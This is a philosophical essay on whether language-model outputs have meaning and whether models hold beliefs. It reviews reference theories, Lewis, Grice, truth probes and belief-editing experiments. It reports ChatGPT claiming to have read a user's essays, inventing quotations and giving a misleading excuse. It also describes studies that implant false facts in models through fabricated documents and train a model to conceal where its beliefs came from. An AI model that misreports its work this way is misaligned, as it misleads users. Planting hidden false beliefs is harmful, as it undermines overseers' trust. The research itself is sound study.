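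The argument is only as strong as the judgement that the new name refers. We observe only that GPT-4 produced a certain text, which defenders of the library view would also expect, since models learn to continue prompts in plausible ways. So perhaps the defenders' best reply is to keep the account of derivative meaning for ordinary text and deny that invented names refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply. "Marion Starlight" would then work like the blank in a riddle, which readers fill in using the other words. Robespierre may not even be the only solution, because Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also served on the Committee and was guillotined on the same day.

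This reply is harder to accept in the case of the picture. If a model labels a square "Zib" and writes that Zib is to the left of the tower, we can check the picture, so it would be odd to insist that the sentence is neither true nor false.

For such cases, defenders of the library view could instead say that the user's request gives the new names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald objected that the same prompt could come from a random process. But on their own account, a sentence that arises by chance from random words has no meaning. Such a prompt would then not be a request, and it would be less clear that the names in the answer refer to anything.

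### Reference as a profile of relations

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that much of this debate oversimplifies reference by treating it as a single link between a word and a thing. We cannot look inside other people to find such links, so we judge that someone is referring to Paris from how they use the word, distinguish cases, accept corrections and continue the conversation. Rhee therefore proposes that reference consists in a referential profile, a structured set of relations that together lead to one thing or topic. A person's profile for "Paris" might include descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and ways of correcting mistakes.

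Training turns patterns in how people use the word "Paris" into numerical relations among a language model's weights and activations, although the model has no childhood memories of the city. The context then activates some of these relations and suppresses others, so the model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. As indirect evidence for this, Rhee cites research on internal features that respond to particular entities. Rhee concludes only that the model's words have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on human language.

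Profiles help explain how a model handles a name with several bearers. Koch's appeal to design does not explain this by itself, because developers build models to continue all the uses in the training data. But profiles cannot replace the chain of communication. Luke still refers to Peano even though his profile for "Peano" contains little more than a false description that fits Gödel. Rhee therefore offers profiles as an extension of externalism, not a rival to it.

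### Why a word that refers is not yet a belief

A photocopier can produce the word "Madrid", with its usual reference, without believing anything about Madrid. The name's history connects it to the same city in "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", so that history cannot show which sentence a system believes, if it believes either. Lederman and Mahowald argue from words to beliefs, but they rely on names that a model did not inherit and on the claim that attitudes would best explain those names.

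If someone has a belief, inherited reference can still help to settle what it is about. Luke believes that Peano proved incompleteness, and the history of the name explains why his belief is about Peano and not Gödel. But it counts as a belief because of how Luke uses it. He writes Peano's name in an exam because he wants to pass, and he infers that Peano was alive in 1931. When his lecturer explains that the proof was Gödel's, he corrects his notes and gives a different answer next time. The history of the word "Peano" gives us no reason to expect a model to act, infer or correct itself in these ways.

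## How inference, convention and intention give words meaning

The chain of speakers that connects a chatbot's "Madrid" to the city passes on a meaning the name already had. To explain where such meanings come from, philosophers often look at how people use words. Some accounts explain meaning by the inferences people draw, others by the conventions they share or the thoughts they intend to communicate. A model trained on text reproduces many of these inferences, but it is much less clear that it takes part in a convention or intends to communicate anything.

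### Postage stamps and conceptual roles

According to conceptual role semantics, a term gets its meaning from its role in a person's thinking, especially the inferences that connect it with other terms. Newton's second law, f = ma, is a common illustration. Most people who learn it could not say what force or mass ultimately is, but the equation means something to them because they know how each quantity depends on the other two.

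*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) applies this idea to AI. Its main example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody considers all these possibilities when learning the term, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that its meaning cannot come from the things it refers to. These cases all share the same role, in which someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When credit cards came to count as payment, people immediately knew that they could use them to buy stamps.

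On this view, a model that has learned how stamps, letters and delivery go together has acquired part of the meaning of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach such connections because people's concepts shaped it, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. As evidence, they cite researchers who aligned the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them, without knowing in advance which words matched. They add that researchers can't determine what a model's words mean from its training data or architecture, so they have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

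Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The same role on Twin Earth

The standard objection to conceptual role semantics comes from Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. In the University of Washington's teaching notes, an Earthling and Oscar, a counterpart on Twin Earth, are in exactly the same psychological state when they think about what each calls "water", so the word has the same role in their thinking. But the Earthling's word refers to H₂O, while Oscar's refers to XYZ, a different liquid that fills Twin Earth's rivers. If a word's role determined its reference, both words would refer to the same liquid.

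The example also works for language models. Suppose developers on each planet train a network from the same initial weights on the same texts, written before anyone knew chemistry. The trained models will be identical, so "water" will have the same role in both. But if their words refer to anything, "There is water in the well" is about H₂O when the Earth model produces it and about XYZ when the other model does, a difference that nothing in the weights explains.

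Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional aspect of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. But they define conceptual roles by relations between internal states, and the relation between the word "water" and the liquid in a river is not internal. It would be easier to defend a divided account of meaning, in which a word's role explains how people reason with it and its history determines what it refers to. A model's words could then have both kinds of meaning, if they can inherit their reference from earlier speakers.

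The people in the Twin Earth example have the same problem as models, so the example does not show that models are worse off. A text-only model does lack part of a word's role. People connect "water" to the sight of a river and to reaching for a glass, as well as to other words. Piantadosi and Hill agree that Bender and Koller's octopus could not pick out a coconut. They compare this to not knowing that water is H₂O, and point out that people who lacked that knowledge still meant something by "water".

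### Lewis on truthfulness and trust

The words "Madrid is the capital of Spain" could have meant that cats like fish. The philosopher David Lewis tried to explain what makes one possible meaning the actual one. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, he thought of a language as a mapping from sentences to propositions. A population uses one such mapping, L, if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L, which its members keep up because they want to communicate. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes him as saying that being truthful in L means trying never to utter sentences that are not true in L. Being trusting in L means believing that the sentences other people utter are true in L.

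The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what makes this a convention. Put together with the MIT notes, the conditions are roughly these:

1. Everyone in the population is truthful and trusting in L.
2. Everyone believes that the others are.
3. This belief gives each person a reason to be truthful and trusting too.
4. People prefer that everyone conforms.
5. A different language could have served the same purpose.
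6. All this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Schwarz notes in *Language Use Without Trust* that Lewis originally required only truthfulness and added trust later. A user can trust a chatbot that is not truthful in Lewis's sense. A user who believes Claude's answer about Madrid is being trusting in English, but Claude is truthful only if it tries to say what is true, and training it to give accurate answers may not be enough for that. To be a party to the convention, Claude would also need beliefs about what other speakers do that give it a reason to conform, so a system without beliefs cannot be a party, however accurate its answers are.

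Lewis's account explains what it is for a population to use a language. It leaves open whether a sentence can have its conventional meaning when its producer is not a party to the convention. Leighton points out in *Do LLMs Speak?* that a map can be right or wrong about where a river runs, although it has no beliefs or intentions. Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots to chess programs. We can interpret a program's output as chess moves even though the program is not intentionally following the rules. They think we can likewise interpret a chatbot's output as English if the chatbot acts in accord with the language's conventions.

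ChatGPT is more like a chess program than a sign at a railway station. The sign's designers decided what its messages would report, but nobody at OpenAI decided what ChatGPT's "that" would refer to in a particular conversation. A chess program can also make moves its designers never considered. However, chess notation and the position on the board determine which move the program has made, whereas the words of an English sentence often leave open what it says, because the same words can follow more than one convention. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada, but it may be about the back of a car in Britain. Many philosophers think only the speaker's intention can settle which the sentence means on a given occasion.

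### Grice on what speakers mean

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) begins by distinguishing two uses of the word "mean". In the first, to mean something is to indicate it, so if certain spots mean measles, the patient has measles. The second leaves room for error, since three rings on a bus's bell may mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and there are empty seats. Grice wanted to explain this second kind of meaning.

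Grice argues that acting with the intention of making someone believe something is not enough to mean it. A murderer might leave another man's handkerchief at the scene so that the detective will suspect that man, but the handkerchief does not mean that the man did it. It is also not enough to intend the audience to recognise the intention. Herod openly wanted Salome to believe that John the Baptist was dead when he presented her with John's head, but Grice denies that Herod meant this by presenting it.

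Grice finds the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If I show Mr X a photograph of his wife being embraced by Mr Y, he will become suspicious whatever he thinks I intend. If I draw the same scene, he has a reason to be suspicious only if he realises that I am trying to tell him something and not just doodling. So, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends

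(a) to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief;

(b) the audience to recognise this intention; and

(c) this recognition to be part of the audience's reason for responding in that way.

Grice did not think speakers consciously go through these steps. He thought that what a sentence means in general depends on what people mean by it. According to the University of Washington's notes on his theory, this makes speaker's meaning the more fundamental notion.

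Few people would say that a chatbot clearly has all three intentions, but it doesn't follow that its sentences are meaningless. Grice was inclined to say that a red traffic light means that traffic is to stop, although it would be odd to say that somebody meant this by the light's latest change. He thought this meaning still involved somebody's intentions, but they need not belong to the thing that produces the signal. Leighton gives examples of human speakers who also seem to lack some of the three intentions. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie makes herself understood, but she probably has no intentions about whether her parents recognise her intentions.

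### The argument that chatbot output is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from a less demanding requirement than Grice's. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain communicative intentions and other attitudes.
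2. Language models do not have these intentions and attitudes.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge Sita's statement false, because she meant the animal. A speaker's intentions also seem to settle whom "she" refers to, and whether calling a boy of 130 cm "tall" means tall for a five-year-old or tall for a human being.

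They then extend the point to every word. Since any string of letters could mean countless things in other possible languages, a speaker must somehow pick out one set of conventions. Speakers can do this without thinking about conventions, as young children do before they are able to think about them. Sita has the right implicit intention if a thought involving her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat".

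To support the second premise, they argue that a model's tokens often do not match meaningful words, and that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. They add that training rewards only predicting tokens. The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or proteins, so they think a model cannot detect that its vectors represent language at all.

These arguments are weaker than the ones for the first premise. Although a token enters the network with the same vector every time, attention then adjusts the activations to the context, as with the two senses of "capital". Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models distinguish between fine-grained senses of a word. They explain that training pushes the activations for "racket" in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when the text mentions a "din". That an untrained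 network could have learned about proteins is little evidence about a network that has learned English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would do better to argue that a model's states can distinguish the two kinds of bat without being about bats.

### Replies to externalists and to defenders of conceptual role

Externalists object to the first premise because a speaker who knows almost nothing about Peano can refer to him by using his name as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that such speakers succeed, but they say this is because the speakers implicitly intend to defer, which they think a model cannot do. Even a model that could defer in general would need more specific intentions to choose between the meanings of "bat".

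Cappelen and Dever propose that a word used by an AI system refers to the dominant causal source of the information associated with that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model has a single vector for "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. If the boxer Muhammad Ali were the dominant source, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to a theory that gives each name one source, but it has less force if the source can vary with context, because the model's activations for the name will be different in a conversation about a bank account than in one about boxing.

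Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their reply to defenders of conceptual role with "and", which should be the easiest case. Someone who uses the word properly will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer each of A and B from "A and B". Suppose a model's outputs always follow this pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an AND-gate, an electronic component, follows it too, since its output is 1 only when both its inputs are 1. But 1 and 0 can stand for high and low voltage, or for a light's being on or off. The gate behaves like "and" if 1 stands for "true", but like "or" if 0 does. So the pattern gives "and" its meaning only if A and B already express propositions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's sentences do.

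Piantadosi and Hill could answer that a model's "and" has far more connections than a logic gate does, because it joins sentences about stamps, rivers and Madrid. These connections rule out many interpretations but, as Twin Earth shows, still leave more than one. The same is true of the connections in a human mind. If people need something besides conceptual role to give their thoughts content, we should ask whether a model could have it too.

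Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the view that chatbot output has derivative meaning, as a photocopy does. They accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because the copier preserves what the author wrote. To show that models are different, they imagine a community whose language, English*, has the grammar of English but entirely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that a model's outputs do not depend on whether its training text is intelligible in English. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks whether a page was written in English or English*. Since they think photocopies are meaningful, this thought experiment cannot show that a model's outputs are meaningless.

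### How meaningless text could inform its readers

People learn a lot from chatbots, which would seem surprising if the outputs were meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call ersatz meaning. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like an English sentence, a passer-by would automatically read it as if a competent speaker had written it, while knowing that no one had. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people read chatbots' outputs the same way, and that the pretence is useful.

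For example, suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. The user takes the word to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. The sentence is true on this interpretation, so the user gains a true belief.

Choosing a helpful interpretation of a chatbot's sentences does not explain why they are so often true when interpreted that way. The ant's trail would be true only by luck, whereas a chatbot's answers about mammals are reliable because training made them depend on what people have written about mammals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, since tree rings are reliable too. But they acknowledge that if the chatbot has not told the user anything, the user has not learned about bats from testimony,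 and they leave open how else to explain what the user has learned.

### Fabricated quotations and slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić describe the debate in terms of three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, meaningful outputs require communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs are meaningful. Cappelen and Dever accept that chatbots have communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires them.

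Stone and Stojnić start from a conversation in which ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays. When she asked why it never mentioned Madonna or Instagram, which she had written about, ChatGPT replied that her line about Madonna had stuck with it, and it quoted a phrase about Instagram. Guinzburg answered that she had not written those lines. To call the quotation fabricated, we have to take ChatGPT's words to be about her essay and to mean that the phrase appears in it. The same applies to its later excuse that it could usually read articles on the publishing site Medium but had trouble with those on Substack, another such site. Stone and Stojnić call this excuse misleading because ChatGPT had not read the Medium articles either.

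The example shows that when people criticize chatbots, they ordinarily treat the chatbots' sentences as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the sentences are meaningful, because they could describe the same failure in terms of ersatz meaning. They could say that ChatGPT produced a string that would be false if a person had written it, and that readers were likely to believe it. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome, but they worry more that the same reasoning would imply that much of what people say is meaningless too.

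Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but a slip of the tongue makes it "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The contestant has said something false and will lose the point, despite not intending to use the word "rats." Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

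Stone and Stojnić explain such slips with psychologists' models of speech. The thought of a cat activates the word "cat" in a speaker's mental dictionary, but it also activates related words, and sometimes the speaker says one of those instead. What the speaker says depends on which word this process selects, and the word's meaning comes from its history in the language. They argue that language models also select words, through patterns of activation that training has linked to earlier uses, so the models' words have their ordinary meanings whether or not the models have intentions.

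Stone and Stojnić take a similar view of pronouns. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", people hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even if the speaker explains that it was supposed to be Thatcher. They conclude that a rule of English, which matches the object of one clause with the object of the other, overrides the speaker's intention. But some sentences have more than one permissible structure. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz may have poked Phil in response or joined in by poking Stanley. When a chatbot writes such a sentence, something in its processing would have to determine which structure it has produced. If nothing does, that sentence has no definite meaning, though other sentences might still have one.

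Hattiangadi and Schoubye can also reply that the contestant and the doctor have minds. The contestant intends to speak English and has a concept of rats, and the doctor meant the message for someone. These cases show that a sentence can have a meaning its speaker did not intend on that occasion, but not that it could have a meaning if its producer had never had any intentions or concepts.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that Sita's implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and what she says. Stone and Stojnić hold that which word she uses depends on which item her mind selected. Both accounts rely on the inner cause of her words, and both imply that she said something false about an animal. They differ on whether that cause must itself be about bats or need only select an English word with the right history.

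Evidence that a model's internal states represent bats would threaten Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise, but Stone and Stojnić do not need such evidence. On their view, ChatGPT's side of the conversation with Guinzburg would have had the same meaning if hidden human workers had written it, or if a simple program had assembled it from retrieved passages. Since the workers would have had beliefs and the program would not, we cannot infer from the meaning of a chatbot's sentences whether the chatbot has beliefs.

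## Finding belief-like states inside a model

The meaning of a chatbot's sentence does not show whether the chatbot believes it, so some researchers look inside the network. They can record every activation while a model processes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", whereas nobody can record every neuron in a human brain. Asking the model what it believes is less useful, because its reply is more output that may also be false.

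Researchers have looked for a general state that would separate the sentences a model treats as true from the ones it treats as false. Finding a state that represents Madrid as the capital of Spain would not be enough, because the model might be in much the same state when it processes those words in a novel, a question or a list of common mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare the more general state to a tag. The model would mark a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and rely on the mark when generating text.

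### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. Researchers make one in four steps:

1. They write a list of statements and label each one, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, for a token at or near the end. Information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last tokens can reflect the whole sentence.
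3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. The probe never receives the sentence itself, and the model's weights do not change.
4. They test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different topic.

The simplest probes are linear. If h₁, h₂, …, hₙ are the activations and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are the weights the probe has learned, it computes

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ and P(true) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

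For example, if there were just two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, then z would be 2.5 and P(true) about 0.92. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built truth probes from small neural networks. They used 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, training each probe on five topics and testing it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, Meta's LLaMA-30B, and added 10,000 statements about capitals. Depending on the topic and the layer, the probes were right 69% to 97% of the time, compared with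 about 50% for guessing.

### When the sentences contain "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's statements included hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated versions of some of them, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again. The table shows the results for one late layer.

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 82.1% | 76.6% |
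| Negated sentences, after training on ordinary sentences about other topics | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| Negated sentences, after training on ordinary sentences about every topic and negated ones about the other topic in this table | 56.8% | 62.9% |

A result of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probes tended to get these sentences backwards. Perhaps they had learned to detect words that belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do. That would work for ordinary sentences, but it would also give a high score to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, and then labels a cow on sand as a camel.

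Researchers can add more negations to the training data, but they can still label a statement only if its truth is settled and unambiguous. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about morality or the minimum wage. Nearly all the remaining true statements are also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to scientists, so a probe could be detecting any of these properties rather than truth. The state for Spain's capital raised a similar doubt, since it might track only which city people call the capital.

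### A probe that needs no labels

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that avoids labels. They used pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If a model represents one member of the pair as true, it should represent the other as false, so the probe's outputs should satisfy

P(x) + P(not x) = 1

A probe that gave 0.5 to every sentence would also satisfy this equation, so the method penalises a lack of confidence too. For each pair, the error is

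(1 − P(x) − P(not x))² + (the smaller of P(x) and P(not x))²

Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have an error of 0.25, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have an error of 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have an error of 0.0001. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, reducing this error pushes the probe towards extreme numbers however uncertain the model is, so the outputs cannot measure how confident the model is.

Burns and colleagues reported that their probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. That advantage would be exciting if it meant that a model could represent a statement as true while calling it false. But the probes were only 62.1% accurate on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

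The equation is also too easy to satisfy, because the probabilities of any claim and its negation add up to 1. For example, the negation of "x is true and most people believe it" is "x is false or most people do not believe it." A probe that detected the first property in one sentence and the second in the other would fit the equation perfectly. So would a probe that only tracked grammar, giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it, although its outputs have nothing to do with truth.

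Levinstein and Herrmann's probes often found this grammatical solution. At one layer, the average output was 0.990 for ordinary sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, although only about half of each group were true. The error at that layer was 0.003, but the accuracy was 57%. Accuracy over all their runs was between 50% and 57%. This method cannot score below 50%, because researchers may choose which end of the scale to call "true". Burns and colleagues had tried to hide the grammatical difference by rescaling the two groups of activations to have the same average and spread, but this did not hide it for these simple sentences.

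### What newer probes detect

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could transfer from one kind of statement to a very different kind. Their probes, trained on statements comparing two numbers, scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish and English translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares this with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. The classifier scored 0.49, so wording alone does not explain the probes' success. However, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements, scoring 0.07 in a model with 13 billion weights and 0.55 in one with 70 billion.

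Negation now looks like less of an obstacle. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards. In the early layers of an eight-billion-weight Llama model, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on negated sentences. In the middle layers, such probes did well on both kinds of sentence. Activations apparently reflect a sentence's phrasing in early layers and something closer to its truth in later ones. This difference between layers cannot fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, since they used late layers. But their model was older, and their probes were more flexible, which may have made it easier for the probes to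 learn irrelevant patterns.

Probes still do poorly when a sentence takes several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on a similar task with two cities scored only 0.57 on sentences like this. A probe trained on the five-city sentences themselves scored 0.82, so the model had some of the information but encoded it differently. The first probe's low score would not have been evidence against belief if the model had not counted the cities, as most people don't at a glance.

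Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth direction for simple facts changed almost completely when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts about cities when the prompt included this question. Perhaps a model does not have to assess whether a sentence is true until the prompt includes a question about it. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann had similarly proposed looking for truth representations under prompts that tell a model to think hard about a statement.

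*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test. It covered definitions, empirical facts, logical truths, ethical judgements and facts about fictional worlds, and a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. This breadth makes it less clear that the probes detect belief. Someone can agree that "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" without believing that Frodo existed. A defender of the belief interpretation can say that the sentence is short for a claim about what happens in a novel, which is true. If that reading is wrong, the probes may instead be detecting what it would be correct to say in the context.

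The same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, little better than chance. The researchers got these answers by asking a model science and mathematics questions, then repeating them with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a person might sensibly change their mind after hearing from someone with a doctorate in mathematics, and if the model had also changed its mind, a probe that classified the new answer as true would be working properly. A probe trained on every kind of example together could detect the sycophantic answers, but it had learned from answers that the researchers had labelled as lies, so its success does not show whether those answers were lies.

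### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a state that a probe has found is worth calling a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. The examples in the table are invented.

| Standard | What it requires | A state that fails it but meets the others |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state usually marks truths as true, on topics where we expect the model to know the answers | A model learns from a consistent but fictitious encyclopedia. Its state matches the encyclopedia on every topic and guides its answers, but most of what it marks as true is false. |
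| Coherence | The marks on related sentences fit together, including negations, combinations and paraphrases | The state is right about simple sentences on every topic and guides the answers, but it marks both "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is not in Spain" as true. |
| Uniformity | The same pattern marks truth on every topic | One pattern marks truths about cities and an unrelated pattern marks truths about numbers. Each is accurate, coherent and guides answers on its own topic. |
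| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | A pattern marks truths correctly and consistently on every topic, but no later part of the network responds to it. |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because researchers need somewhere to start, even though the model with the fictitious encyclopedia apparently has beliefs, just false ones. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly starts by assuming that its speakers can tell whether it is raining, and only later looks for their mistakes. The uniformity requirement is also partly for the researchers' benefit. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model with separate marks for cities and numbers would have beliefs in some sense, but it would be hard to discover what it believed about a new topic.

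Use matters most for Stalnaker's account, on which a belief has to guide action. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe these forecasts, because he buys shares according to his own. Similarly, a probe might extract true information from a model that doesn't use it.

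### Changing the state and watching the output

To test whether a model uses a belief-like state, researchers can alter the state and see what else changes. Marks and Tegmark found a truth direction by comparing average activations for true and false statements. They then asked a model whether a statement was true or false, and shifted its activations along that direction before the rest of the network ran. Shifting the activations for a true statement towards falsehood made the model more likely to call it false, and shifting them the other way had the opposite effect. A probe's accuracy can't show this effect, because a probe reads activations without changing them.

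However, the direction might control only which of the words "true" and "false" the model produces. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test. Suppose a model advises someone who wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the newspaper. This prediction also depends on the model's goals, since a model whose goal was to get the person wet might now recommend the umbrella.

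There is some evidence that the most uniform truth directions are not the ones that models use. Ying and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred the right answer to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Shifting the activations along directions specific to one topic or dataset raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while shifting them along a general truth direction lowered the odds by about 7%. They suggest that the model uses the specific directions and that the general one may just be a mixture of them. The effects are small, and the model was a fairly small Llama, but the results show that a state can do well on uniformity even if it does badly on use.

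Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues located the part of a model most responsible for placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The edited model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The edited state looks like a belief that guides action across tasks, but it was poorly integrated with the rest of what the model represented. When a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

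### Implanting false facts

Training a model on fabricated documents is a more thorough way to change what it treats as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used articles, textbooks and other texts that treated a false claim as fact, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained a Llama model on 40,000 such documents for each false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this with stating the fact persuasively in the prompt and with editing the weights directly, as Meng's team had done.

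The trained model relied on the higher temperature when answering direct questions about cakes, and also when writing code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery or an estimate of the bakery's maintenance budget. Persuasive prompts had similar effects, but direct editing mostly failed. The researchers also challenged the models by telling them that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles, and by having another model argue with them over four turns. Prompted models often gave way, while models trained on the documents usually kept to the implanted fact and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent.

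A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model seems to meet the condition on action in one setting but not in the other. Perhaps it has two conflicting beliefs in separate compartments, as Stalnaker thought people sometimes do.

Surviving a challenge is also not clearly a sign of belief. A baker who believed in baking at 450°F would reconsider given good evidence for 350°F, and integration requires beliefs to respond to evidence. The experiment would be better evidence about belief if it compared the model's responses to good and bad arguments. A model that gave up the false fact only when the argument was good would look more like a believer than one that never gave it up.

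Slocum and colleagues also applied standard truth probes, which usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most implausible claims. In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a probe specifically to find the false ones. It detected most of them, but it missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The fabricated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up traces of these, so detecting a claim does not show that the model disbelieves it.

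Training a separate model for each false fact takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to create one model that would treat any statement in a special part of its prompt as something it already knew. They trained it on documents about many false facts and tested it on others. They counted an answer as a success only if the model relied on the statement and never mentioned where it came from. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model still gave up a false fact more easily when challenged than a model trained on that fact alone.

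The researchers also rewarded the model directly for not mentioning the prompt. But a model could learn not to mention the prompt without believing anything new, so they looked for signs of disbelief in its activations. They used a technique that translates activations in the middle layers into the words those activations make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were prominent when the original model processed a false statement, but in the specially trained models they were about as rare as they were for true statements. This is some evidence that the training changed more than the wording of the answers, but it does not establish belief, because someone absorbed in a novel may not be thinking "false" either, even though they don't believe the story.

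### From features to beliefs

Chalmers argues that researchers should try to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence, and not just the concepts that are active inside it. He calls this propositional interpretability. If the concepts of killing and humans are active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that expects an earthquake is very different from one that aims to cause one.

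Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log" that would list a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, followed by the goal of making that move. The log could include judgements, which are active at a particular time. He expects to find these in a network's activations. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and in a network, standing beliefs of this kind would correspond to the weights.

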